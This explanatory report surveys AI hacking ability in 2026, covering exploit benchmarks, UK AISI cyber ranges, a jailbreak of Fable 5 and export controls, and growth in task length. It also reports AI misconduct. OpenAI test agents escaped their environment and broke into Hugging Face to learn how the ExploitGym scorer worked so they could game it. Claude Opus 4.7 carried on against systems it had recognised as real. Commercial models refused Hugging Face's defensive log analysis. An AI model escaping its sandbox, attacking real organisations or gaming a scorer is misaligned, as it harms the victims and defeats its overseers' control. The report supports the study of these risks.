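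Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it feared that attackers might benefit first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could start fixing important software before other models caught up. Carlini and colleagues, like Schneier, expected defenders to have the advantage in the end, after a period that "may be tumultuous". They also said that they had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a better coding model is likely to get a better hacking model too, and withholding this one could only delay attackers' access to similar abilities. In May, Cheng and colleagues estimated that delay at six to twelve months.

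### What ExploitGym measured

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, is a set of 898 tasks for measuring how well agents build exploits. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed it, with advice and some help from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each task is based on a real flaw that developers have since fixed. The agent gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to produce an exploit that takes control. Of the flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

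In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt and two hours per task. Wang and colleagues switched off the software's standard defences. They also removed the AI companies' filters to measure the models' abilities rather than what the public could get them to do. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences switched back on.

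| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 898 | Solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 tasks, or 5% of the total, and a real attacker would usually have to find the flaw first. The 17.5% therefore does not mean that the model could exploit about one in six of the flaws in Marlow's software.

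In other ways the 17.5% understates the model's ability. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that they thought only 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable with the defences off (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved 25–29% of the solvable tasks. It also ran out of time on about a quarter of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours instead of two, it kept solving more without levelling off, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour.

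The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on which successes are counted. Both agents often took control of the program through a different flaw from the one they had been given. If those cases are included, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 37 tasks to 16. Excluding them is better for comparing how models handle the same problem, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three groups, by 22 to 12.

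GPT-5.5 produced exploits cheaply, costing about $35 per task on average, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. Ordinary users could not have produced them at that price, however. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual filters back on and gave the model the standard instructions, it made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

ExploitGym is more independent than Anthropic's own tests, but not fully independent. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials and gave the model an extra file of instructions. A Claude model was the only judge of whether those exploits used the intended flaw, while for most other models two AI judges had to agree or a person decided. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge made 2 errors in 58 cases, both times accepting an exploit that used a different flaw. The figure of 157 may therefore be slightly too high, but errors at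 that rate could not explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview had a much larger lead over GPT-5.5 on a second test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, and keeps standard defences on. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, the ability to run any code, on 21 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It also found that some people who had called the two models equal were relying on results from an earlier version of Mythos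 Preview.

Mythos Preview's lead did not last long. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the same test by early September. Researchers can therefore no longer use ExploitBench to compare the best models.

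In November, OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber, at first available only to approved users, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, the model solved about 436. That is nearly three times as many as Mythos Preview solved six months earlier, and around three-quarters of the number thought to be solvable. Some of the gain could be due to more time or more attempts per task.

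### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

The best-known criticism of the April announcement came from AISLE, a start-up that builds AI systems to find and fix software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All of them recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler 27-year-old flaw. Many sceptics quoted these results, including Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus, according to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

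Fort had done much of the searching by choosing which code to show the models. In a real program the flaw could be in any of thousands of files, and a useful tool must not report flaws in files that have none. After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed six of the models the developers' repaired version of the FreeBSD code. They still reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs, though one model was right every time.

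A false-alarm rate like that would make most of these models useless without a good system for checking their reports. In a program with 1,000 pieces of code, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but raised a false alarm on two-thirds of the others would report ten real flaws and 660 false ones. The rate might well be lower on ordinary code, because repaired code looks a lot like the broken version.

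*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, tested how much the hints mattered. Several models searched the whole file containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and none of them found it. They came closer when they saw only the right function (a short, self-contained piece of a program), but they found the flaw reliably only after being given a precise description of how it worked.

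AISLE then produced better evidence for its case. In its *System Over Model*, small models used the company's own simple scanner to search whole programs without hints. They repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new ones that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. The new flaws answer the main objection to Fort's original test, because nobody could have pointed the models towards flaws that nobody knew about. AISLE stressed that its models cost much less for a given amount of text, but cost per confirmed flaw would be a fairer comparison, because it would include the time people spend ruling out false alarms.

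Results from a few well-tested programs also suggest that earlier tools were already good. One of these programs is curl, which is widely used for transferring data and which its developers had reportedly checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

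The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations, by contrast, was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, which weakens the increase as evidence in its favour. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

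The criticism therefore weakens the impression that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws. It casts little doubt on the claim that AI can find serious flaws in large numbers, and it makes that claim more worrying because anyone can download the small models.

The criticism is much weaker on exploits. Fort asked the models how they would exploit a flaw but did not have them build anything, and wrote that the test did not show they could do the whole job. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that both AISLE and a second group that had reproduced some of Anthropic's findings left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits. ExploitGym tested this directly. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, while Opus 4.6, which had found hundreds of zero-days, solved 15. The critics were right that Anthropic had no lasting monopoly on building exploits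 either, but the models that caught up were new frontier models from OpenAI, not small or old ones.

Finding flaws and exploiting them remained separate abilities in later models. In July, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as the company's best model at finding flaws but well behind it at building exploits. Anthropic attributed the gap to not having trained Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, though it had said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for such skills either.

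### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and account checks that limit what users can get a model to do. If a user asked for help with something like hacking, an older, weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of defenders could use it.

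Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

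The department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The immediate cause of the controls seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

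Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave users no special capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. AISLE had made a very similar argument against Anthropic in April. These results are a good reason to think that this particular jailbreak was minor, although they come from a company that badly wanted its product back on sale.

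It remains unclear whether the government was right to worry about Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked across many kinds of request could give an attacker much of the capability Anthropic was reserving for defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers had not found such a jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually.

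On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them altogether, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic still offers two separate versions. Fable 5.2, which has safeguards, has been open to anyone since 9 November, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security work or biomedical research have to apply and pass Anthropic's checks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

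## British tests of whether a model can take over a network

A working exploit may give an attacker control of one program on one machine. At Marlow, the attacker would still have to get from that machine to the central server and then to the customer database. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still reported that AI agents failed at such long sequences of steps. The best public evidence of how quickly this changed comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

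AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023. It first questioned the models in a chat window, then set them small puzzles that required breaking into a program to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

Each puzzle tests only one skill, though, and an intrusion requires many in sequence. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own cyber ranges because public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use to spot an intruder.

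### How AISI builds and scores a range

For its early ranges, AISI had experts build a network of simulated machines and plant flaws in it, each leading towards the next. The model started with access to the network and had to carry out the attack without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four connected sections, fewer than Marlow's sixty laptops. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps.

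AISI counts how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The average is useful because two models that never finish can still differ a lot in how far they get. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a coarser score that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85. The best models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so the scores probably understate what an attacker with more money could achieve with these models.

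AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. An earlier figure was 14 hours, so such estimates are rough.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network of the same size in one important way. It has no security staff and little defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alerts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Before Mythos Preview, the best model on The Last Ones was Opus 4.6, which completed 15.6 steps on average. Its worst run reached step 11 and its best reached step 22, according to the sceptical blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026). The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was the first model to finish, and it averaged 22 steps, about as far as Opus 4.6 got in its best run.

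AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did even better. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs | not completed |
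| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

With only ten runs, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed the Cooling Tower range, which no model had done before, and that makes it more likely that it really was better.

Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to the power grids and other infrastructure that Halstead discussed in 2025. It has only seven steps, according to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, but they were evidently hard. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the parts that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later successes are also weak evidence about real power stations, because Cooling Tower has no defenders either.

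AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

*AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* argued that even this result was less impressive than it sounded. A model that finishes 3 runs in 10 needs three or four attempts per success, which the post priced at $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work, and would probably succeed the first time.

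The calculation was reasonable in April but out of date within weeks. It implies a cost of about $900 per run and, with 6 successes in 10 runs, about $1,500 per success. If the human needs 20 hours instead of 14, the human would cost between $2,500 and $3,800. The post's point about reliability has held up better, because a failed attempt on a live network can alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

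AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Counting the small puzzles too, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The models' own safeguards barely hindered the tests.

If that lag held, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight developers could match the most recent gains that quickly.

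### Zero Energy

AISI wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer. It spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to design, build and secure Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC reviewed the design.

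AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Its designers did not build in a route through the network, so a model could get through only by finding weaknesses they had missed.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
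| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and its median cost was about equal to the hourly rate for a human expert assumed in the sceptical blog post.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. People had spent five months building the range, and some news coverage compared the two times. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one.

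The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but every run was on the same network, Zero Energy. That result is consistent with any true success rate on Zero Energy above about 78%. It provides much less information about how often the model would succeed on other networks, which might lack the weaknesses the model found in this one.

AISI seems to have been most surprised by the models' methods. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI, as quoted by Thesis9, called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, Claude had relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools.

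Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Alongside the results, the NCSC published a warning to organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The results have several important limits, most of which AISI stated itself. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that people who wanted broader access for security work would face extra checks. Such safeguards can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, but they help only as long as attackers cannot get round them, steal an approved user's account or find a similar model without them.

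Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to the model. This is probably the test's most important limitation. The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours, so an alert security team would have had most of a day to notice the intruder and lock it out. But many companies have nobody watching their networks at night, and Marlow may have nobody watching at all.

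Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that models have become too capable for the simpler tests and that evaluators probably need to include people who can detect and counter an attack. They note that adding defenders costs much more and makes the result depend on how good those defenders are. For example, a model might beat the security team at a small firm but fail against a bank's.

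A setup error also let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began like an attacker who already had some access, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. The error matters less when comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones, because models also start The Last Ones with access to the network. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version.

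Finally, the network was smaller than most companies' networks and ran entirely on the company's own simulated machines, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that these differences made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. An intruder had less to search, but also fewer mistakes to exploit and no employees to trick. The models also had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

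AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this kind of network, where more time or better set-ups could only help the models. It is less clearly right for real companies with active defenders, where the success rate could be much lower than 12 in 12.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, when it released the model in November. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. The results are mainly evidence on the second criterion, and their strength depends on whether a network without active defenders counts as hardened.

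### How quickly task lengths are growing

AISI has too few ranges to measure how fast models are improving, so it uses the small puzzles instead. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level, usually 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double.

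In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this an upper bound, meaning that progress was probably at least that fast. The report found that models with a 50% success rate had gone from tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 to tasks of more than an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

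The difference is larger than it may look. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

- With a doubling time of 8 months, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year.
- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

A one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in two years at the slower rate and to 34 hours at the faster one.

The difference between the November and February estimates may come from their starting dates rather than from faster progress between those months. The February estimate covers only models since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, while the November report went back to early 2023. The starting date makes a similar difference in data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons mainly for software engineering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence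 Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019–2025 but 131 days since 2023.

Independent estimates are close to the faster figure. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which applied METR's method to five sets of mostly hacking tasks, gives doubling times of about five months.

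AISI's estimate also does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time.

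AISI also no longer had tasks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's horizon precisely. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the results cannot distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 100. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep the scores low enough to compare. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### Was 2026 a jump or a continued trend?

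Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the new models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that these abilities "follow a longstanding trendline" and gave two main pieces of evidence.

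The first was an early 2025 forecast about SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software problems. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole described as only slightly above the projection.

This is good evidence that a careful forecaster could have expected much better coding models by 2026, but weak evidence that hacking ability did not jump. SWE-bench Verified does not test hacking, and because its scores cannot exceed 100%, they have little room to show a jump. A rise from 80% to 93% also means about two-thirds fewer failures. In a few months, the scores went from seven points below the forecast to six points above it, which looks more like an acceleration than a steady climb.

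Meserole's second piece of evidence was AI's record of finding real software flaws. An AI system found one in a widely used database program in 2024, researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 zero-days in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 flaws by that August. These examples show that AI's ability to find flaws had been growing for some time. But the groups searched different software with different budgets, so the counts can't be used to extrapolate a trend. The counts also leave out exploits, where Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models was largest.

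AISI, by contrast, wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, called the change a "step-change". But AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's estimate that both models were some months ahead of its trend also suggests a real but moderate jump.

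Part of the disagreement is about which trend to use. The same model can be far ahead of a trend with an eight-month doubling time, somewhat ahead of one with a 4.7-month doubling time, and roughly where a forecaster expected on a coding test. Meserole was right that rapid progress was predictable, and also said clearly that the threat was real. But AISI's data fit poorly with the stronger claim that the hacking ability of the spring 2026 models was on trend.

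AISI's scoring of its ranges can also make steady progress look sudden. As with the ten-action intrusion at Marlow, small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long sequence. By the same crude calculation, going from 96% to 98% per step would raise the share of runs that complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones from about 27% to 52%. The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from about 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first Mythos Preview.

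The same caution applies to Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. AISI thought the older model might have got through with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests models' hacking abilities, provides a more gradual comparison of the same two models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
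| Attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Attacks on real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Attacks on real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Attacks in several stages | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved any of Irregular's "elite" challenges, the level above hard. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded at least twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in every row, only months after Sol's release in July. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than one would infer from Zero Energy, where successes rose from none to 11 out of 11.

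These later gains make it less likely that the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-time departure from the earlier trend. AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and, according to Thesis9, saw no evidence in December that the acceleration was slowing. Results on Zero Energy cannot show how fast progress has become, because AISI does not know how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

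## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike the networks in AISI's tests, which nobody was watching, Hugging Face had a security team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not identify who was behind it.

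### What Hugging Face found

The intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend before the company stopped it. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company found no sign of changes to its public models and datasets or to its published software. Such changes could have done much more harm than the theft, because they could have spread to anyone who downloaded the altered files.

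Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It also hired outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys. The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse it with commercial models, which blocked the work, and then did so in hours with an open-weight model.

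Axios later reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents had run their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of AI hacking ability, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* by the security firm Recorded Future.

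Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. So many failures give defenders many chances to notice an attack, but the agents kept trying other routes and were active from 9 to 13 July. They also seem to have been fairly careful. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira, a co-author of Hugging Face's later technical report, says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated its potentially destructive commands to cloud services.

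### How OpenAI found that its own models were responsible

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face suggested that the intruder was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Under both explanations, somebody had decided to attack the company.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its models, whose hacking ability it had been testing internally with their refusals reduced. The models had left their test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to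 release, carried out most of the intrusion.

The July statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. But the company's August report shows that OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request and found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test, ExploitGym, worked. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting them. This corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the models had broken in to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

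If OpenAI had not found the connection, the case might have been recorded as an attack by an unknown criminal or state. Investigators usually infer who is behind an intrusion partly from the motive, and they would not have guessed this one from the list of stolen files.

### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, before the Hugging Face intrusion, which was the first case of its kind to become known. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that they knew of no attack that AI had run from start to finish.

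Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but they could reach real systems because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. In one test, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website, so a model looking for the company could attack the real site. The models used basic techniques. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of data from a live database. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

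Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had reason to think their targets were fictional. That explanation fits some runs better than others. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the systems were real and carried on, although in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In a separate incident, a newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading much into this difference, because the tests were not a controlled comparison.

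Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, also during a test by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the model had altered the company's internal systems. Google knew in July of three cases involving its Gemini models but disclosed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Willison also relayed Google's statement that the model had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

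Four leading AI developers have therefore had accidents of this kind, but the cases are not fully independent, because Anthropic's and Meta's both came from tests by Irregular. The public count is probably too low. Marlow would notice a ransom note, but it might never learn about an intruder that copied a password, got what it needed for a test and left.

### Adding accidents to a forecast

Forecasts of cyber risk usually start with people who want to attack somebody. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, sets out nine models that estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. This is reasonable for a study of misuse, but the models estimate zero harm when there are no willing attackers, as was the case in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

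The simplest estimate of this kind is:

successful intrusions per year = *A* × *p*

Here *A* is the number of willing attackers and *p* is each one's chance of success in a year. Accidents add a second term:

successful intrusions per year = (*A* × *p*) + (*R* × *q*)

*R* is the number of times developers run a capable agent on a hacking task, and *q* is the chance that a run ends in a break-in at a real organisation.

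Anthropic's review gives a rough value for *q*. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of those runs hit the same organisation, so about one organisation was broken into for every 47,000 runs.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack and each has a 2% chance of success, which gives 20 deliberate intrusions a year. If AI developers also make 500,000 test runs a year at Anthropic's rate per organisation, accidents add about 11. If arrests and account bans then halve the number of attackers, deliberate intrusions fall to 10 but accidental ones stay at about 11. The numbers of attackers and runs are invented, so the example shows only how the two terms behave.

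The estimate of 11 is also very uncertain. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 31, even if accidents happen independently. The Hugging Face case suggests that they may not. Hundreds of agents worked together there against one main victim, so a forecaster could count the case as one intrusion or as 700 events, one for each agent. If accidents cluster like this, most years would look safer than they are and a few would look much worse.

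Anthropic's rate should not be applied to the much larger number of agents doing ordinary work, because the models in its review had been told to hack something and lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour. Ordinary agents could still cause accidents, but the review does not show how often.

Better models could raise or lower *q*. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed when it attacks a real system, but it may also be better at recognising that the system is real and more inclined to stop. There is no such offsetting effect on *p*, the chance that a deliberate attacker succeeds.

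To forecast damage rather than intrusions, each term has to be multiplied by the average harm per intrusion. That average has probably been lower for accidents so far, since an agent trying to pass a test has no reason to demand a ransom. Accidents could therefore add many intrusions to a forecast but little to expected annual damage. The exception would be an accident at a hospital or a power company, where an intruder could do serious harm without meaning to.

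Forecasts of when a new kind of attack will first occur also need to account for accidents. Developers have the most capable models before anyone else and test them with safeguards off, so an accident can happen months before a criminal could do the same thing. In 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The Hugging Face case is evidence against that forecast if the forecast includes accidental attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether criminals could have carried out such an attack by then.

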